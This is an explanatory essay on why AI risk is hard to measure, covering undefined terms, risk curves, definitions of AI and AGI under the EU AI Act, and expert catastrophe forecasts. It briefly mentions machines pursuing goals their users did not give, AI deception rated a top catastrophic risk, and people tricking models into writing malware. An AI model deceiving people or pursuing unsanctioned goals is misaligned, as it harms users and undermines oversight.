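# Why AI risk is hard to measure: undefined terms and the problem of quantifying risk for new technologies

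## The dispute over measuring AI risk, and what a risk estimate is

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face or writing a program. A risk estimate for such a system states what harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Engineers have made such estimates for nuclear reactors since the 1970s, and the law now requires something similar for AI. The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on systems that pose more risk, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found that the European Commission had presented no specific method for calculating that risk. People disagree about whether a sound method exists, partly because the two sides use the same words for different things.

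### Parnas and Kartoun

Most of the dispute appears in a short exchange in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In October 2017 the software engineer David Lorge Parnas published a column there called *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Parnas had first heard the term "artificial intelligence" more than fifty years earlier and was still waiting for a scientific definition. He feared that AI methods produce programs nobody should trust, while other people feared that AI would make humans superfluous or help authoritarian governments concentrate power.

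Parnas's argument concerns heuristics, which are rules of thumb based on experience rather than theory. People can use them fairly safely because most people stop when a rule recommends something stupid, but a computer carries on. Parnas therefore wanted programs that can be shown to behave correctly in any situation that might arise, and that warn their users when conditions fall outside those the program suits. While examining a 1967 doctoral thesis, he tried a program that supposedly understood questions about drawings, and he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that the program was not designed for "antagonistic users". Parnas also thought programs that almost always work were dangerous, because people learn to depend on them and may miss a failure.

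Parnas (1988) had made much the same complaint three decades earlier. Parts of the 2017 column are now out of date. It described character recognition as an unsolved problem and said there was no reason to believe that artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, were a practical way to solve problems. Nearly all the systems people now argue about use neural networks. The column's concern about unknown limits has held up better. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers fit the internal structure of these systems to data, and so have no complete blueprint of the systems' logic.

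Uri Kartoun replied in the February 2018 issue with a letter titled *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*. Kartoun pointed to the harm people have done with simple tools. A handful of leaders used swords, rope and horses to control vast populations, and the hijackers of 11 September 2001 took over airliners with knives. Kartoun considered it an open question whether "self-motivated machines" (roughly, machines that act on goals their users did not give them) are more harmful than Palaeolithic tools. Kartoun accepted that an incomplete definition of AI makes the risk harder to measure, but still wanted computer scientists to develop an equation before the technology became widespread, modelled on Frank Drake's equation for the number of communicating civilisations in the Milky Way.

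Parnas replied in the same issue that he did not share the fear that humans would become superfluous, which Kartoun had attributed to him, and repeated that his concern was untrustworthy programs. He wrote of the equation, "Without a definition, no formula can reliably predict the risk of using it."

Kartoun compares the harm people have done with swords over thousands of years with the harm a future machine might cause. Nobody can say which is larger until both are expressed in the same form, such as deaths per year. Parnas's reply is a strong objection to a formula for everything sold as AI, but a much weaker one to a formula for something specific. His own column recommended studying questions such as whether a computer system can safely control the speed of a car that is following another car. The task and what would count as failure are clear, and nobody needs a definition of intelligence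 to answer the question.

The systems have since changed in ways that make this remedy harder to apply. A language model is a program that developers fit to huge amounts of text so that it predicts how a text continues, and then usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a system, now often a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, that takes many steps to complete a task with little human direction. Neither has a fixed list of tasks. An engineer can test a cruise control in the situations a car meets on the road, but people keep using language models in new situations.

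### Hazard, harm and exposure

Risk analysts have had trouble with definitions too. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and advised authors to define the word for themselves and state their definitions clearly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably.

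Safety engineering has a standard vocabulary, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies it to the most advanced AI systems. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is the damage itself, which analysts count in units such as deaths or dollars. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, and the AI Act defines it in almost the same words. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but someone in a rowboat runs a great risk and a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one.

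In AI the hazard is often an ability, such as skill at finding flaws in other people's software. Developers can test for abilities, and Touzet and colleagues found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at these tests. They object that a test score is only an input to a risk estimate, because an ability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. A high score doesn't show who would misuse the ability, what they would target, or what defences they would face.

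To link a hazard to harm, an analyst needs a scenario, which is a stated sequence of events leading from one to the other, and needs to know how often that sequence has a chance to start. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow a scheme from the study of natural disasters in which exposure means the people and property a hazard could affect, and vulnerability means how susceptible they are to it. For a machine in daily use, a more practical measure of exposure is the amount of use, in miles driven or tasks run. The choice of measure can change how large the risk appears, as Gasiola and colleagues show by contrasting the chance that one interaction causes harm with the chance that at least one does so during a year.

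Suppose, for example, that one in ten million conversations with a chatbot leads to a serious injury, and that users hold a billion conversations a year. The chance per conversation looks negligible, but the expected number of injuries is 100 a year, and a year without any is practically impossible. A company that quotes the chance per conversation and a regulator that quotes the expected injuries per year are both correct. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which companies that assess their own systems choose whichever interpretation suits them.

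Some of those injuries might have happened anyway. A fraudster who writes letters with a language model may have written them by hand before. The baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system. Uplift is the change the system causes in some part of that risk, such as the number of fraudsters or their success rate. Analysts who leave out the baseline attribute all fraud involving the system to the system itself.

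### Three questions, and why one number is too few

Kaplan and Garrick reduced the whole business to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. A full answer is a list of such triplets, and they defined risk as that list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

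The more familiar definition of risk is expected damage, calculated by multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding up the results. It has a unit, such as euros per year in the example from TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk*. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading, and two made-up scenarios for the same technology show why.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance of happening at least once in 50 years |
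|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.02 | about 40% |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 0.05% |

The expected total is 0.12 deaths a year. A technology that killed one person about every eight years and never did anything worse would have the same expected total. Here, five-sixths of the total comes from scenario B, which will very probably not happen in anyone's lifetime. Someone who watched the technology for fifty years would most likely see few or no deaths, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that scenario A was the only risk.

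The ranking is also sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of B. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000,000, B's expected toll falls to 0.01 deaths a year, which is lower than A's. Estimates for an event that has never happened can easily be off by a factor of ten.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole distribution. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get the chance of damage at least as great as any chosen level. Here the chance of 10,000 or more deaths in a year is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of two or more is just over 1 in 100. They call the plot of these chances the risk curve. A decision-maker can still reduce the curve to a single figure, but only after seeing what information is lost.

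Regulators face this choice in practice. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if expected damage is the only test, an extreme but very improbable harm can end up in the lowest risk class. They describe an alternative in which regulators assess severity first and estimate probabilities only for systems whose possible harms are grave enough. They think the AI Act already leans this way because, with some exceptions, it prohibits certain uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, without first requiring an assessment of how probable the harm is. Under a severity-first rule, regulators would study scenario B and might pass over A.

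An obvious objection to defining risk as a list is that nobody can finish the list. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 American government report on nuclear power, said they worried about unforeseen accidents that the report left out. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding an "other" line with its own probability. They argued that there is always some evidence about that line, because no unlisted accident has happened so far. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how much the years without such an accident should lower that probability.

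For a young technology, years without a disaster provide little evidence about the risk. If unlisted disasters had a 1 in 10 chance of occurring each year, ten quiet years would have a probability of about 35%, so a quiet decade is mild evidence against a rate that high. But it barely helps distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, because a quiet decade is at least 99% likely under either. AI developers also replace their systems far more often than utilities replace reactors, so quiet years with an old model may be poor evidence about a new one.

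### Chance and ignorance

The probabilities in the table mix two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation. A fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six, and studying the die further won't reveal which throw. The other, which risk analysts call epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. Touzet and colleagues judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because historical data are scarce, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and the models' behaviour in a laboratory may not match their behaviour elsewhere.

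A single figure can hide how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. Suppose an analyst is certain that scenario B has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. A colleague thinks it equally likely that B is impossible and that its yearly chance is 1 in 50,000. The colleague's average is also 1 in 100,000, but the colleague would learn a great deal from a study that settled whether B is possible, while the analyst would learn nothing. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" only for how often something would happen in repeated trials, and "probability" only for a degree of confidence. Their fuller definition of risk replaces each probability with a spread of confidence over possible frequencies.

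An older question is whether such a spread means anything when there is hardly any evidence. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) proposed reserving the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. A risk in this sense requires a group of similar cases with known outcomes, now called a reference class. The frequency of an event within that class is its base rate. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many will. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The manufacturer may still estimate the odds of success, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat those odds as an objective probability.

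Kaplan and Garrick held nearly the opposite view. They answered people who say they lack the data for a probability by arguing that without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". The disagreement is partly verbal, since Knight accepted that people must act on estimates, and Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a state of knowledge. But there is still a real question about how much weight a number deserves when it has no base rate to support it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight describes all gradations between the insurer's case and the unique one. He notes that cases can sometimes be grouped differently, by taking one person's judgements across many situations and asking how often they proved right. Modern expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, uses the same idea when it tests the specialists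 on questions with known answers.

AI risks fall all along this range. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) think estimates may be feasible for a system that follows explicit symbolic rules in a controlled environment. They are much more doubtful about general-purpose systems such as language models. They observe that it is easy to foresee people tricking a model into writing malicious software, but unclear how to estimate the probability of this before the model is in wide use. After release, frequent and visible harms become easier to estimate because people can count them, but a catastrophe that would happen only once does not.

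There is also no neutral way to interpret a gap in the data. Gasiola and colleagues note that if an event is missing from the records, a strict frequentist may put its probability at zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior judgement and arrives at a probability above zero. The frequentist rule would reward a company for collecting as little data as possible. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under more than one interpretation of probability, which at least shows how the choice affects the estimate.

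To estimate AI risk, an analyst has to settle what counts as AI, which is where Parnas started, and then decide which harms count as a catastrophe and what unit to measure them in. Kartoun left open whether self-motivated machines are more harmful than ancient tools. To compare the two, an analyst has to ask whether a machine that pursues goals is still a tool, and how the calculation changes if it is not. The analyst then has to structure the scenarios, using either a single equation like Drake's or a fuller model of causes and effects. Each step in the scenarios needs a probability, taken from past cases or expert judgement and checked against what has actually happened. Analysts can complete more of this process for some AI risks than for others, and that determines which risks they can measure.

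## What counts as artificial intelligence

In 2017 Parnas was still waiting for a scientific definition of artificial intelligence, although many had been proposed. Ten years earlier, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected 71 definitions of intelligence and added their own. Paul Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviewed 100 legal definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A third of the jurisdictions have no definition, and another quarter use one so loosely worded that it would cover a cheap calculator or a sundial. A sundial meets such a definition because it takes in sunlight and gives out information that people act on.

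People also define AI for different purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone, and distinguishes definitions for building the technology from those for studying its effects or regulating it. A researcher can use a vague definition to decide which projects belong to the field, but someone estimating risk often needs a precise one, because calculating a rate requires dividing by the number of systems, and a vague definition makes that number arbitrary. Murdick and colleagues, whom the Institute for Law & AI cites, found that the definition of AI research also affects which country appears to be ahead.

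### Technique, task, likeness and general ability

The simplest kind of definition is a list of techniques. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, listed them in an annex, from machine learning (methods that fit a program to data) to ordinary statistics. Anyone who can inspect the code can apply such a list. But a spam filter and a weapon can use the same technique, so the list is little help in judging possible harm. It also goes out of date when somebody invents a new method.

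Other people count a program as AI if it does certain tasks, such as translating, recognising faces or playing chess. But tasks stop counting as AI once machines can do them. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), recalls how researchers redrew the boundary between machine and human after each advance, including the programs that beat people at chess and Go. Anyone recording AI accidents by this definition would have to stop including a kind of program just as it became common.

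Likeness to humans is an older standard. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Krafft and colleagues found that policymakers favour definitions based on human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions. But likeness to humans is a poor guide to danger. A program that constantly searches the world's software for flaws doesn't resemble a human, yet criminals could do great damage with it.

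Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that made no reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they considered an agent π, meaning anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and defined its intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The environments are all the ones a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight. By this measure, an agent is more intelligent the better it does across many environments, with simple environments counting for more.

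Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complex one scores about 0.21. A second agent that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one scores about 0.18, so it counts as less intelligent.

Nobody can apply the formula as it stands, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The length of that program also depends on the programming language. If another language swapped the two lengths in the example, the rival would win by 0.27 to 0.13. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable agent close to the top score. Even a practical version would give a risk analyst a scale with no cut-off, so somebody would still have to decide what score counts as AI. A thermostat,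 for example, would probably score slightly above zero.

### The legal wording

The most influential legal definition of AI comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The EU AI Act follows it closely, and Weitzel describes the Act's definition as the most common one. The table compares the revised OECD text with the Act's, piece by piece.

| Element | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
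| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | same words |
| Independence | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Change after release | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Aims | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | same words |
| Operation | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | same words |
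| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | same words, given as examples |
| Effect | outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | same words |

Much of this definition excludes very little. It covers systems that "may" adapt, so a system that never adapts can still qualify, and nearly all software produces outputs that influence something. Only the word "infers" is left to separate AI from ordinary programs, and people disagree about what it covers.

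The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. The Commission published draft guidance at about the same time and a final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in July. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the Commission intends to update them in light of experience.

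Linear and logistic regression are borderline cases. These old statistical methods fit a simple formula to past data, for instance to predict whether a borrower will repay. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) welcomed the suggestion that they might fall outside the definition, but found no obvious logic in which examples were included and excluded. The Commission also excludes chess programs that search through possible moves and judge positions by rules of thumb, although AI researchers worked on such programs for decades.

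One reason the Commission gives for excluding a system from the definition is that a basic statistical rule could match its performance, even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticises this as a strange ground for exclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. The criticism seems right from the standpoint of risk, because a person wrongly refused a loan suffers the same loss whether the bank used a logistic regression or a neural network.

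### Artificial general intelligence

Much of the argument about catastrophe concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do all the kinds of mental work people do. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the start of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition of AGI or named a test for it, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

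They may have meant different things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view generality is separate from level of ability, so the early language models could be general without being very good, while a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Joscha Bach, a researcher who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better from far less reading.

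In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they propose a test for it. The test gives equal weight to ten mental abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which the designers of most modern intelligence tests rely on. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and none for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the researchers' website still gave 57% as the latest score, although OpenAI had released newer models.

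The total depends on how the scores are combined. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system that retains nothing between sessions can still earn points for speed, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also publish the separate scores, which are more useful to a risk analyst than any total. For example, a system without lasting memory would struggle to carry out a plan over several months unless its users gave it a substitute, such as a file of notes.

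ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, considers a system to be AGI if it can learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the adapted software and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

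ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. This is reasonable, since the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, while the definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn. But it shows how much broader a definition can be than its test. A forecaster who had equated AGI with a high score on ARC-AGI-3 would now have to say that AGI exists, and the test's designers would disagree.

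Different definitions of AGI can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks against several families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on human abilities or learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, there was too little evidence that the systems were replacing workers to reach a conclusion. Astra's results have since weakened the negative finding on learning efficiency.

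Aguilera Briones also stresses that whoever sets the threshold decides when a company may announce reaching it, and that the announcement can move share prices or trigger regulation. In 2018, Kartoun suspected that the incomplete definition of AI might be "self-serving".

Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, have proposed another framework, which divides general intelligence into ten faculties and measures systems against human abilities. Nineteen years earlier, Shane Legg, a co-author, tried to define intelligence without reference to people, using the set of all computable environments instead. The new framework presumably uses human comparisons because researchers can test people but can't test a system in every computable environment.

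### How a boundary changes a rate

The definition of AI can change an estimate of risk. Suppose a broad definition covers 10 million systems, which cause 1,000 incidents in a year, or 1 incident for every 10,000 systems. A narrow definition covers only AI agents. There are 10,000 of them, and they cause 100 of those incidents, or 1 for every 100 agents. The second rate is a hundred times the first, even though the systems and the harm they caused are the same in both cases.

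Both rates are correct, but they suit different purposes. An insurer covering all 10 million systems needs the broad rate. A company about to install an agent should pay more attention to the narrow rate, because almost all the systems counted in the broad one are unlike its own. Outside the narrow class, there were 900 incidents among 9,990,000 systems, or about 1 in 11,000.

Trends are just as easy to distort. If people install another 10 million spam filters next year and none of them harms anyone, the broad rate halves to 1 in 20,000, even though the agents are as dangerous as before. If a regulator instead decides that 5 million simple regression tools, which caused 50 of the incidents, are not AI, the remaining 5 million systems account for 950 incidents and the rate nearly doubles to about 1 in 5,300. A newspaper could report either result as a change in the safety of AI.

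### Testing Parnas's claim

Parnas is right to object to a formula without a definition when the formula gives the rate for a whole class, because nobody can count the members of a class until its boundary is set. In the letter to Communications of the ACM, Kartoun had hoped that an equation would define "the boundaries of machine intelligence", but an analyst needs a boundary before collecting the numbers that go into the equation.

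The boundary doesn't have to be scientific, however, as long as two people who apply it get the same count. An analyst could list 400 products, call them AI and calculate their accident rate, and the result would be sound even if the list didn't help explain what intelligence is. But the rate would hold only for those products. To apply the rate to another product, the analyst would need a reason to think that product resembles the listed ones in whatever causes accidents.

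Measuring the risk of a single system doesn't require a definition of AI, as with the cruise control, and this holds even for a general-purpose model if its use is fixed. For example, a hospital that used Astra only to book appointments by telephone could count the calls, the wrong bookings and the patients who missed treatment, and compare them with the record of its human receptionists. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, lawyers at the firm Linklaters similarly think the grey area in the AI Act's definition may not matter much in practice, because the Act's main duties fall on narrow categories of use, and technology sophisticated enough for those uses will often clearly be AI. Their argument is weaker where a simple technique can do a sensitive job, as in the loan example.

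"Astra" is not a specific enough name for a risk assessment, because the system's score varied with its settings and surrounding software. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 17.5% on the low reasoning setting and 62.7% on the highest. The adapted setup also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the score on the highest setting rose to 98.6%. The hospital would have to name the version, the settings and the surrounding software, and repeat the assessment whenever any of them changed.

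With that proviso, the reply to Parnas works for systems in use. It doesn't work for systems that nobody has built, because an analyst has to describe them rather than point to them, and the description then serves as a definition. Outsiders have nearly the same problem with models that companies keep to themselves. The AGI Society notes that the proof OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. People outside the company know that model mainly by what it has done.

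Small changes in how AI is described can move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert forecasts with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The full automation of labour, a similar-sounding outcome, reached even odds only in 2116. The forecasts predate the advances of 2026 and the dates are probably too late, but the 69-year gap between them is a reason to be careful with wording.

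Differing definitions of AGI also cause errors when people combine estimates. Suppose only a system that can replace a whole research staff could cause a catastrophe, there is a 40% chance that somebody builds one by 2035, and a catastrophe would follow in 5% of those cases. The chance of catastrophe is then 2%. Someone who already calls today's models AGI should put the chance of AGI at 100% and the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 2%, which gives the same answer. But someone who combines the 100% from this definition with the 5% from the stricter one gets 5%, even though the arithmetic is correct.

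A fixed test protects against this kind of slippage. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, gave a 50% probability that an AI would score at least 95% under that definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% probability by the end of 2030. Others can check that forecast, but it covers only the score and doesn't estimate harm.

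### The precedent of nanomaterials

Regulators have faced a similar problem with nanomaterials. A substance can behave differently as a fine powder than it does in bulk, so regulators wanted manufacturers to assess nanomaterials separately, and had to define which materials they meant. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition. Broadly, a material counts if at least 50% of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in at least one dimension.

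The 50% refers to the number of particles, not their weight. Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of spheres 50 nanometres and 5,000 nanometres across, all made of the same substance. The smaller spheres make up half the powder by number but only about one part in a million by weight. Whether the powder counts as a nanomaterial therefore depends on which measure the definition uses, just as whether a system counts as AI depends on which of the two definitions one uses.

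The 2011 text let regulators lower the 50% share where concerns such as health or safety justified it. In June 2022 the Commission revised the definition, keeping the size range and the 50% share but removing the option to lower that share and limiting the definition to solid particles. This made the rule more predictable for manufacturers, but it still only identifies which materials need attention. Manufacturers have to establish separately whether a given material is toxic.

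Andrew Maynard, a scientist who works on the risks of new technologies, once favoured a regulatory definition of nanomaterials but argued against one in "Don't define nanomaterials" (*Nature*, July 2011). He objected that materials do not become dangerous at any single size, and that the risk also depends on properties such as shape and surface chemistry. A single definition would therefore cover harmless materials and miss harmful ones. He proposed that regulators instead list the properties that matter, set values at which each would trigger closer study, and revise the list as evidence comes in.

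AI regulators have an even harder task because they have no measure as stable as the nanometre. The nearest substitute is computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The United States used a similar threshold in the 1990s to restrict exports of "high-performance computers", starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, and the controls still became steadily less effective.

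Maynard's proposal carries over to AI fairly well. Regulators could list properties such as a system's skill at breaking into computers, how long it works without supervision, or its access to bank accounts, and decide what level of each calls for a risk assessment, instead of drawing one boundary around AI. Weitzel likewise doubts that one definition will suit every area of law, and wants legislators to consider in each case whether it is worse to cover too much or too little. Analysts can do the same by choosing the harm first and then drawing the boundary. For example, the boundary should include logistic regression in a study of unfair loan decisions but can exclude it in a study of systems that break into computers.

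## What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI

An analyst who starts by choosing a harm, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, has to specify how much damage is enough, by what date it must occur, and what "caused by AI" means. Each choice can make the estimated probability several times higher or lower, even among people who agree about everything else.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how large the effect can be. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, surveys this panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The institute compares their answers with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth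 wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since a single airliner crash could kill more people than that. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

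In the same survey, experts also answered questions about a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Today that would be over 800 million people, about 16 million times the lower threshold. The experts answered separately for two scenarios. In one, AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

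| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining the two rows requires a probability for each scenario, and one of LEAP's earlier results is easy to mistake for that. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of the scenario, but changed the wording after readers objected in the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The objection was correct, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. If the rapid scenario had a one-in-four probability, and the slow one accounted for the rest, the chance of a global catastrophe by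 2050 would be about 2%. The same panel's answer for 2050 would then be 62% or roughly 2%, depending on the size of the disaster.

### Thresholds and deadlines

In October 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus had two questions about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032, which differed only in the size of the harm. Forecasters gave an 80% chance of an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 40% chance of one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

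Deadlines matter about as much. If LEAP's smaller event happens at all, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25% and by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying these by 62% gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A longer deadline can even outweigh a higher threshold. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a prediction market that gave a 44% chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070. That was higher than the forecast for a disaster that cost $100 billion or killed a million people within a much shorter period.

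Changing both the outcome and the deadline can nearly remove a disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. When asked about a broader range of severe harm over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of the dispute was evidently about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

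### The MIT and Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures for a much shorter period. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons, and each expert rated only the kinds they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

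Assuming governments and companies add no further safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or skill at cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%, and four other risks also stayed above 10%: weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

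In the study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy, or an equally extreme result in any of seven other areas, including privacy and the environment. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* adds that experts were to use the highest level reached by any type of harm. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore the probability that at least one of the ten types of harm reaches the top level, and the study gives no separate figure for deaths. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) kept the word "or" in its list of harms. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gave the full definition, but its opening sentence described a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

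The financial threshold is probably the easiest of these to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks already did more damage than that every year. One panellist argued that false information would pass the threshold if scams were added to the cost of misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, but few people would recognise that total of many small losses as a single disaster. The same panellist referred to "the catastrophic $20B level", which is not on the published scale, so they may have had the wrong threshold in mind.

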